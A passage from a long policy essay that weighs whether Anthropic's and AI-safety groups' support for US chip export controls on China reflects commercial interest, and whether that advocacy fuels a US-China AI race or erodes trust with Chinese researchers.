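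Chinese open-weight models are the obvious threat to that revenue. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A Mozilla report in September put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Chip controls cannot take Kimi K3 off the market, because Moonshot has published the weights and an American company can run them on American chips, but the controls can make its successor harder to train. Moonshot cancelled a lease of $150 million worth of Nvidia chips after the November rule on renting, which suggests how that might happen.

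At Davos in January, Amodei played down the threat from Chinese competitors, saying that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to one, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). If so, Anthropic had few sales to protect from them at the time. But he spoke six months before Kimi K3 appeared, and the head of a company that needs investors has reason to sound confident.

The controls might also make it easier for Anthropic to buy chips. Nobody has published an estimate of how many chips they free for American buyers, but the number is probably small so far, because Chinese companies took so few H200s even when Washington allowed the sales. If all the approved chips had gone to China, American supply could have fallen seriously, although the January rule has a condition meant to protect it. The leading laboratories now mostly want chips newer than the H200, so H200 sales to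 China would affect them mainly by using factory capacity and memory that the newer chips also need.

The remaining possible benefit is better standing with the government, which a firm line on China is unlikely to have hurt. Reuters' *Pentagon CTO* (2026) reports that Anthropic "aggressively courted" the national security agencies before most of its rivals did. CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* reports that the company won a $200 million Pentagon contract in the summer of 2025 and was for a time the only AI company with a model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

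That advantage has since gone. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, using a rule meant for foreign adversaries, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to WTOP's *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic sued, saying the designation endangered hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September, according to Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026).

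The quarrel was about weapons and surveillance, so Anthropic's views on chips didn't cause it. But it is evidence against the theory that Anthropic takes positions mainly to please the government. Anthropic's chip policy never matched this administration's either, since the administration had approved sales of both the H20 and the H200.

### What the critics say

Nvidia made the accusation most bluntly, after Anthropic published its case for the diffusion rule, including the weak smuggling examples, on 30 April 2025. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). The spokesperson added that China has half of the world's AI researchers.

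Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company," but any company accused of self-interest would say so, whatever its reasons. Nvidia's reply was no better as evidence, because the poor smuggling examples it found in the filing are as consistent with careless research as with a plan to capture a market.

Jensen Huang argued against the policy itself, on grounds that don't depend on Anthropic's motives. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the diffusion rule would force American chip companies to retreat from the rest of the world as they had from China, and that Huawei was already filling the gap. In an interview recorded weeks before the scandal about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, he said of the restrictions, "I think we made a mistake, and this mistake is hard to unwind." Business Today's *Nvidia's China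 dilemma* also quotes him as saying that the Chinese are competitors but "not our enemies", and that anyone who cares about AI safety must open a dialogue.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which a company gets the government to write rules that its competitors cannot afford to follow. His usual target is AI safety regulation. He says a testing agency, a "DMV for AI", would make models queue for approval and handicap the United States against China. According to Kahn, Amodei replies that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies while giving smaller ones an advantage. Amodei says many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models.

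Regulatory capture is a weak charge against chip controls, because chip sellers and data centres handle most of the paperwork, and an American start-up needs no export licence to train a model in the United States. The stronger commercial objection is that the controls are protectionist, since they hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors but not its American ones.

In August 2026, Amodei was defending his company against comments on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker had said there that people he trusted had told him Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." If Amodei did say that, it would be direct evidence of ambition. Anthropic called the story "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. The story remains hearsay, and the alleged remark doesn't mention chips.

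Max von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, and has no chips or models to sell. In November 2026 he told Tom's Hardware, for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that "a lot of these views about AI safety are very genuinely held". He also thinks that commercial considerations play a large part. He said OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", or lasting advantages over competitors, yet are spending enormous sums and preparing to raise money from the public. He fears that governments will let the companies form "a safety cartel".

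Von Thun's account, in which executives both fear Chinese AI and stand to profit from weaker Chinese rivals, is more believable than pure sincerity or pure greed. The executives themselves may not know which reason weighs more. He concludes that governments should worry about safety but not let the companies decide what it requires. He would not close the market to Chinese AI products, but he doesn't say that exporting chips to China would be safe.

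In the same article, Kristy Loke of King's College London, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls the timing of the companies' recent requests to slow frontier development "very suspicious". The requests came soon after Chinese open-weight models began to undercut American prices. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, two months after Kimi K3 came out. That timing is consistent with her suspicion, but also with a response to the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

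The dates support the charge much less well in the case of chip controls. Amodei proposed denying adversaries chips in October 2024, before DeepSeek had released V3 or R1 and when Chinese models were taking few customers from other companies. He could have foreseen the competition, but to be planning for it already, his company would have needed more foresight than the investors who sold Nvidia shares in a panic three months later.

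### The ban that Anthropic did not ask for

In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, American officials were reportedly considering whether to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A ban would have protected a company that sells closed models to American businesses far better than chip controls, because it would have immediately removed cheap competitors, including models already published.

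Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restricting open-weight models. OpenAI signed later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that a ban would not address his main fears. He argued that a model China trained in secret for its army would be just as dangerous if no American business used it, and that a ban on use by legitimate US businesses would not stop criminals who wanted help with a biological weapon. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal."

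He then repeated three requests: keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two would still hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors by making their models worse. But he turned down the measure that would have helped his company most while doing the least for his stated aims. A protectionist would more likely have supported that measure, or kept quiet and let others push for it.

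The statement isn't decisive. Many of the companies that wanted open models are Anthropic's customers, suppliers or investors, and public support for a ban would have angered them. Amodei also declined to endorse the letter because he doubted its claim that wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers.

### What the position costs

Nvidia supplies Anthropic with chips, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months later Amodei compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Few chief executives criticize an investor so harshly. But Nvidia had offered the money six months after the exchange about tall tales, so Amodei had some reason to think he could attack its sales to China without ending the companies' relationship.

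Anthropic also refuses to serve companies that are majority-owned from China. It gives up their business, although outsiders cannot check how much that was worth. Curi reported that Anthropic also left the main technology trade association over the three chip bills, and it thereby lost allies it might need on tax, energy or copyright.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is more informative than adding up these costs. OpenAI also sells closed models, and cheap Chinese models threaten it in much the same way. If that threat were enough to make a company campaign for chip controls, OpenAI should have campaigned as hard as Anthropic. Instead it stayed in the trade association and backed the bills in private, months later. Kasanmascheff cites a Semafor description of OpenAI as reluctant at first. Google, which also makes frontier models, stayed in the association too.

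OpenAI may have had more to lose by supporting chip controls, given its deals with Nvidia and its wish not to cross Trump. Google sells computing as well as models. It is therefore unclear whether chip controls serve an AI developer's commercial interests, since it benefits from weaker Chinese competitors but also from good relations with Nvidia. Anthropic supported the controls, which most of its closest rivals avoided doing. Some combination of conviction and having less to lose by upsetting Nvidia probably explains that better than the benefit of weaker Chinese competitors alone.

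### The controls on Anthropic's own models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It is a version of the company's most powerful model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. By Friday evening nobody could use either model, because the Commerce Department had put both under export controls.

A government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned someone in the administration about the problem. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence, without writing a general rule.

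Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy in the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from this rule because of the harm to American business. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply with the order.

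The government and Anthropic disagree about who was at fault. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says Anthropic refused to withdraw a model whose safeguards had failed, and that the government placed it under export controls within two hours. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious and said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

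CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Commerce let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 two weeks later and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls the shutdown commercially costly but gives no figure, and mentions critics who thought it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. Anthropic's annual sales rate still rose by $18 billion between May and August.

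The harm Anthropic suffered from export controls doesn't rule out a profit motive for supporting them, because Anthropic did not choose that harm. Commerce could have sent the letter even if the company had never said anything about chips. Only what Anthropic did afterwards, knowing the risk, can be evidence of its motives. It was still asking for chip controls in July, and it left the trade association over them in September. Even this is weak evidence, because the bills it supports deal with chips and chipmaking tools, and it can want them passed while objecting to how Commerce treated Fable.

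More awkwardly, Anthropic had asked in March 2025 for export restrictions on some model weights, and it supported the diffusion rule, which contained the first such restrictions. It wanted to stop foreign governments from obtaining the weights. The Commerce Department instead imposed a much broader restriction, which stopped foreigners, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using the product. But both measures treat a powerful model as a controlled good, an idea Anthropic had urged Washington to accept. A purely commercial company would have had reason to avoid bringing its main product under export law.

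Asked in October whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Michael said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He is a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, and handles its relations with the labs. He compared such controls to past limits on exporting encryption. He also questioned companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals don't do it first.

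After that remark, AI companies' views on export policy became harder to interpret. If an official can switch off a company's best product at short notice, the company may support or avoid a policy out of fear. Anthropic took its position on chips before the threat, so the threat can't explain why it first took that position. OpenAI privately backed a measure in November, after the threat, although the White House had not yet endorsed the measure.

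Michael's remark also bears on the merits of export controls. The same law lets the government discipline an American laboratory without a trial or a published rule, though supporters of the controls usually have Chinese buyers in mind. Some people in AI safety might welcome that power, since the letter stopped the release of a model with a known flaw. Others may ask who will decide what counts as a flaw next time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose new model had a limited release at the government's request, said that extensive testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers."

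### The non-profit groups and their money

IAPS, CSET and RAND don't sell AI models, so they earn nothing if export controls weaken Moonshot AI. Critics point instead to their funders and to where their staff go next. Many of these connections lead to Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

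Transformer lists the main links. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during the Biden presidency. Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large funding round named Moskovitz as an investor, along with Eric Schmidt, who was then finishing his term as chairman of the National Security Commission on AI. Anthropic has also hired people from government, including Chhabra, and Sacks has criticised it for hiring former Biden officials.

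These facts show that the people involved were closely connected and that some of them could have gained financially if Anthropic did well. They don't show that the money produced the policy. CSET's director was already asking Congress for controls on chipmaking equipment before Anthropic existed. When the first broad controls came out in October 2022, the company was less than two years old and had no product on sale, so officials had little reason to write them to please Anthropic as a future employer. Open Philanthropy had also given $30 million to OpenAI, now Anthropic's largest competitor.

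The connections also do not determine what people say. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who led Anthropic's first funding round, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Max Tegmark and others, and Tegmark wrote the fiercest attack on Amodei's entente. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published a long criticism of the idea of an AI race with China, in which it named its funder and described the foundation's part in spreading that idea.

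The better criticism of the non-profits is that they are less independent of one another than they look. If one foundation has funded several think tanks and trained some of the congressional staff who read their reports, five organizations that agree may amount to two or three separate opinions. Researchers who share friends and fears can also make the same mistake without being paid to. A senator who wants to know whether the controls work should count the independent data sets and give little weight to the number of signatures.

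### Nvidia and the other opponents

The same questions are easier to answer for Nvidia. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero* reports that the company earned $17 billion in China, 13 per cent of its revenue, in the fiscal year before the April 2025 halt on the H20, and that the halt led to a $4.5 billion charge. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

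Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that companies headquartered in China still accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, or about 8 per cent. At that rate they would bring in nearly $32 billion a year. Hardly any H200s had reached China by then, so much of the hardware presumably went to data centres in other countries. The November rule on renting chips abroad and the similar provision in the AI OVERWATCH Act therefore threaten far more of Nvidia's income than the H200 figures suggest.

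Nvidia worked hard to protect that income. It campaigned against the GAIN AI Act and, like several other technology companies, gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Huang's lobbying helped the company regain access to the Chinese market by December 2025. He also had the president's attention. In September 2026, Trump telephoned him while he was onstage at a conference, according to NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026).

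Nvidia's benefit from freer exports is larger and more certain than any Anthropic gets from restricting them. Nvidia's motive is also easier to infer, since a chip company has a duty to its shareholders to sell chips. Neither fact refutes Huang's warning that a ban would help Huawei. Anyone who judges Anthropic's argument on its merits, despite the company's interests, has to do the same with Huang's.

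The newsletter writer Leighton Woodhouse observes that Huang gains if people see his chips as ordinary goods, because people don't want companies to export weapons. Anthropic has the opposite incentive, because a company that sells models benefits when people believe models are extraordinarily powerful, even if that power frightens them.

Woodhouse finds Sacks harder to understand than Huang, who told an interviewer in 2025 that it might not matter which country got there first. Sacks says that China is only three to six months behind and that regulation would lose the lead, yet he has argued for selling Chinese companies all but the newest Nvidia chips. He reconciles the two by defining victory as a world that runs on American technology. That aim is coherent, but China's rationing of the H200 suggests that Beijing does not intend to depend on American chips. Transformer describes Sacks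 as an investor in both Amazon, which backs Anthropic, and xAI, which competes with it, so his investments don't explain his position in any simple way.

Companies have long cited competition with China to support what they already wanted. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian safety law would let China take the lead. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and manages more than $1.5 billion. He may have believed what he wrote, since someone who expected superintelligence soon would buy those shares. But the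 argument has served the financial interests of the people making it often enough that readers should want more than a sincere tone before trusting the next company that uses it.

### Conduct that would tell the motives apart

Some of what Anthropic has done looks commercial. Its April 2025 filing, for example, argued that the diffusion rule would keep data centres from moving overseas. A data centre in France or Japan doesn't help the Chinese army or make an AI accident more likely, so concern about safety can't explain that argument. A wish to please an "America First" administration, or to keep costs down for American companies, easily explains it.

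Anthropic's proposals for American law are evidence against the charge, because they would limit the speed of its own research. Karpf's objection still applies, because Amodei made them while his company was ahead, and a rule that slows every company would help it stay there. The test of Anthropic's motives will come if Google or OpenAI takes a clear lead. Anthropic will then keep supporting the limits if it wants caution, or start objecting to them if it wants to protect its position.

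The MATCH Act is a good test of whether Huang's main fear is that Huawei will take over the world's AI infrastructure. If it is, Nvidia should want to deny Huawei's suppliers the machines they need to make chips. Such a law would cost Nvidia few sales and would weaken its strongest Chinese competitor. But the trade association Nvidia belongs to opposes the Act, along with the two bills on chips. The association may be worried about retaliation from Beijing or the precedent, but Nvidia could easily say in public that it disagrees.

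The content of private lobbying would also be informative. American rules require companies to disclose which bills they lobbied on and roughly what they spent, but not what their lobbyists asked for. Anthropic's drafts and letters to Congress would support its account of itself if they stress the same dangers as its public papers, and Nvidia's account of it if they concentrate on Chinese prices and market share.

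The most revealing test of Anthropic's motives would be an offer from China to limit its most dangerous AI systems, with inspectors to check them, in return for a steady supply of American chips. If Anthropic supported the deal, profit would be a very hard way to explain it, because its Chinese competitors would have more compute for ordinary products. If Anthropic opposed the deal, that would prove little, because it might do so solely out of fear that an authoritarian state will use AI to gain permanent military superiority, if that is its main concern. Amodei wants to negotiate with Beijing about biological weapons and the pace of development, but he has also written that the United States should not sell powerful chips to China.

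## The charge that the advocacy feeds hostility and damages cooperation

Some critics accept that people in AI safety are sincere about China, but say their campaign for chip controls makes a dangerous race more likely and an agreement with Beijing less likely. They tend to make both complaints together, but the two rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one without the other.

The escalation argument has three premises:

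1. AI safety advocates lend authority to the race narrative, the account on which the United States and China are racing to build decisive AI and one of them must win.
2. Beijing responds by racing.
3. Racing makes a catastrophe more likely.

The trust argument also has three:

1. Reducing the risk from AI requires an agreement between the United States and China.
2. Such an agreement requires Chinese officials and researchers to trust the Americans who propose safety measures.
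3. Campaigning for chip controls costs safety advocates that trust.

Both arguments are charges against the advocates. Chip controls or a president's speech may anger Beijing, but neither counts against the safety groups unless their campaign helped bring it about. Much of the critics' evidence is about the controls themselves or American politicians.

### The security dilemma

The escalation argument relies on what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. A state arms because it feels unsafe. Its rival cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and both end up less safe, although neither wanted conflict.

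AI may make the problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a government can count planes and missiles but can measure a rival's AI only roughly. Two governments can therefore disagree about who is ahead. Each may also fear that the other will advance suddenly once AI starts to improve AI.

A false belief about a rival can start a race to build superintelligence. In a simple example, each of two countries gets 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Both would most like to hold back together. But a country that sees a chance *q* that its rival will race expects 4 × (1 − q) points from holding back and 3 × (1 − q) + 2q from racing, so holding back is better only if *q* is below one third. If officials come to believe that the chance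 is 40 per cent instead of 20, they will expect to do better by racing, even if the rival has changed nothing.

Chip controls change the points as well as the beliefs. Let *s* be a country's score for holding back alone and *r* its score when both race. Holding back is then better if

q < 1 ÷ (1 + r − s).

A chip lead makes it safer for the United States to hold back, because China would start from behind if it raced. It also makes holding back more dangerous for China. But the lead makes racing more rewarding for the United States and less rewarding for China.

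| Country and assumption | *s* | *r* | Holding back is better if the chance that the rival races is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either country, with no chip lead | 0 | 2 | 33% |
| United States, if the lead only makes holding back safer | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| United States, if the lead also makes racing more rewarding | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| China, if the shortage only makes holding back more dangerous | −1 | 2 | 25% |
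| China, if the shortage also makes racing less rewarding | −1 | 1 | 33% |

Amodei is describing the second row when he says that a lead lets democracies slow down, and his critics are describing the fourth when they say that controls frighten Beijing. The points are invented, but they show that nobody can tell from theory alone whether chip controls make a race more likely. That depends on what officials in both capitals believe and how they weigh the outcomes.

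People disagree much less about whether a race would be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues expect developers in a race to have less time for alignment and to take money and staff away from it. The two countries would find it harder to do safety research together, secrecy would stifle public debate, and programmers would loosen restraints to get ahead. The least careful developer could decide the outcome for everyone. If five laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of ignoring a warning that proves correct, the chance that at least one ignores it is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

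Amodei gave the same warning in 2017, when he spoke of the dangers of an AI race between the United States and China "that can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, quotes the remark against him in The Cairo Review and says the risk had become much more pressing by 2025. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the advocates strengthen the race narrative and whether Beijing responds to it.

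### Who made the race narrative

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks and governance of AI at Cambridge, has done much of the research on the race narrative. He, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim wrote *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), a paper on how technology companies use the narrative. Liu presents much of the research in her article for Transformer.

She dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a defence consultancy, and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article that compared the contest to the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, appearing before the Senate because of a scandal over his company's handling of personal data, said that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if the United States restricted innovations such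 as facial recognition. In 2019, before Anthropic existed, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

Safety advocates therefore did not start the race narrative, but they may have supplied the idea that the race has an end point. Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT came out: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to get it would gain lasting dominance. All three had circulated for years among people worried about AI risk. The Cairo Review traces the last one, "decisive strategic advantage", to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who raised it when comparing open with secretive AI development, not America with China. Triolo says that in 2021 and 2022 a general concern about the misuse of AI turned into a concern about China.

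Amodei has also used the narrative himself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites him and Sam Altman as saying that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. The premise is therefore true of Anthropic, and of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed the bill that contains the "Victory Strategy". It is less true of IAPS, whose case against the H200 consists mostly of estimates of computing power, and not true at all of MIRI or PauseAI.

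A group can also ask for chip controls without endorsing a race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue against racing to superintelligence, but they distinguish this from the dominant view in American politics that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China. They argue that the country can pursue such an advantage without racing to superintelligence. However, lawmakers who hear both ideas may not separate them.

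Defenders of the safety groups reply that opponents of chip controls invoke the race with China just as much. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran ads saying that America was in an AI race, and warned that state laws would let China surge ahead. David Sacks and Nvidia want to sell chips to China in order to win the race. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that at an event in September 2025, Amodei called such sales "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su, the head of AMD, saw an opportunity to spread AI built on American technology.

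The race narrative would have had the support of the Pentagon's suppliers, most large technology companies and both parties in Congress even if every safety group had stayed silent about China. The groups could plausibly have made it more persuasive, but nobody has measured whether they did. A legislator who discounts what Palantir says about China, because Palantir sells software to the army, might listen to people known for worrying about AI.

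### The effect on American regulation

The narrative of a race with China can raise the risk even if Beijing ignores it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that both American parties now judge AI rules by whether they would hold the country back against China. At the Axios event, Senator Ted Cruz said the United States should put beating China ahead of regulating AI. David Sacks said DeepSeek's release of R1 proved that Trump was right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung" American companies.

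Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies, and that these companies cite the threat of Chinese AGI to resist rules that would slow them down. If they are right, citing that threat makes the American race less safe, whatever China does.

The evidence for this effect is stronger than for the one on Beijing, because people who resist regulation openly cite China as their reason. This effect also does more damage to the safety groups' own aims. A group that wants compulsory testing of AI models has to answer the objection that China will not wait, which is harder if the group has spent the year warning that China is close behind. Anthropic's answer is that chip controls would give Congress room to regulate. Such regulation has not yet followed, and in September Trump rejected both new guardrails and a slowdown.

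### Whether China is racing to AGI

Chinese policy documents support the critics' view that the narrative misdescribes China. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most detailed plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through whole economies, rather than to a weapon that one country gets first.

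Beijing has also not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese scientists disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to it, and he and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think that true AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world.

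In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers do not expect AGI soon, and that it is unclear whether the country's leaders want it. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors."

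He probably goes too far if he means that Beijing treats AI as an ordinary industry. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was "a strategic technology" and that China must master high-end chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment, and a Reuters report that the authorities had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. Beijing could also have plans it hasn't published. But a secret project on the American scale would need several times as many advanced chips as any Chinese laboratory is known to have, and would be hard to hide. Xi also warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges" in the same speech, so he was not dismissing safety when he called for chips.

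The research that critics cite against the race narrative also weakens their claim that the narrative provokes Beijing. By 2026, Americans had been talking about an AI race for nine years, and the chip controls had been in force for four. If the Chinese government is still not racing to AGI, neither the talk nor the controls have yet driven it to do so.

Rendall and colleagues answer that China may feel compelled to race later, if the narrative takes hold. Triolo conceded something similar in 2025, writing that officials in Beijing knew about the idea of decisive advantage but had probably not thought through what it implied. Premise two is therefore a forecast, and nobody can cite it as something the advocates have already caused. It could come true quickly, though, since one decision by the Politburo could pool the country's chips.

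Supporters of the controls could claim some credit for China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. If she is right, selling them chips might tempt them into the race the critics fear. But the shortage is only part of the explanation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the AI+ plan closely matches how the party saw the technology six years earlier, before the first broad controls.

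Beijing has responded much more visibly to the controls than to the narrative. It has restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, pushed its own chip industry and rationed purchases of the H200. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which the United States takes harsher measures and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. In The Cairo Review, Triolo fears that Beijing might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if it thought American companies were close to AGI with chips made there.

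These are serious drawbacks of the policy, but the safety groups probably deserve only a small share of the blame for them, and of the credit for any good the controls do. Officials adopted the 2022 controls mostly for military reasons, and a scandal and an election did more than the groups did to advance the chip bills of 2026.

### What the advocacy costs in trust

The most direct evidence about the advocates comes from researcher Zilan Qian's post *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. According to the reply in Silicon Ranch, she describes American AI researchers who told Chinese nationals about their work on chip controls, or assumed that the Chinese supported the controls. She asks why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research. She thinks equating controls with safety hinders AI safety in China and abroad. A Chinese scientist who asks for safety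 tests at home may then appear to want to help Washington.

Silicon Ranch accepts that the Americans were foolish to assume that everyone who fears extinction must support the controls, but denies that the damage is a reason to give them up. It ranks controls combined with talks first, controls alone second and talks alone last. It compares the combination to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while helping other countries with reactor safety and waste.

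Comparing chip controls to nuclear non-proliferation makes them look more acceptable than they are. Most countries without nuclear weapons signed a treaty giving up the right to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. China made no such agreement over chips. The author also concedes that controls "slightly" hinder engagement, and that holding back China's frontier models hinders it unnecessarily. Neither writer has more than anecdotes about how much engagement is lost.

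Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that at one meeting, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance" in AI, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Her account suggests that American rhetoric can weaken Chinese advocates of caution, though in this case the rhetoric came from the White House. Anthropic did welcome the plan's language about denying adversaries computing power, but the participant was objecting to the line about dominance.

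Chinese researchers who object in public also tend to object to government policy. In spring 2026, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argued that barriers raised in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide, according to The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. That April, the State Department had told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about Chinese companies copying American models. Anthropic accuses Alibaba and others of the same thing, so a Chinese reader could easily see the company and the State Department as partners.

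Some barriers to cooperation have little to do with chips. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mention that the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List. Triolo says that such listings make it harder for Chinese organizations to join international conferences. A safety group can support limits on chip sales and still object to blacklisting a research institute whose scientists it wants to meet, but few outsiders will notice the distinction unless the group makes it publicly.

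Some evidence also suggests that trust has survived. In the spring of 2025, a few months after Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, researchers met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The Cairo Review describes Anthropic and RAND as major supporters of controlling AI through compute, and lists both as participants along with Chinese researchers and academics. That support did not keep the Chinese scientists away. However, none of China's leading AI companies came, and an agreement would have to cover their models.

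Cooperation on safety may not need much trust. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. Rendall and colleagues give a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. It did so while CoCom was keeping other technology from the Soviet bloc. This reasoning applies to research that each side can use on its own, but a promise to slow down would still require each to trust that the other was keeping it.

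### Whether a chip lead gives Beijing a reason to bargain

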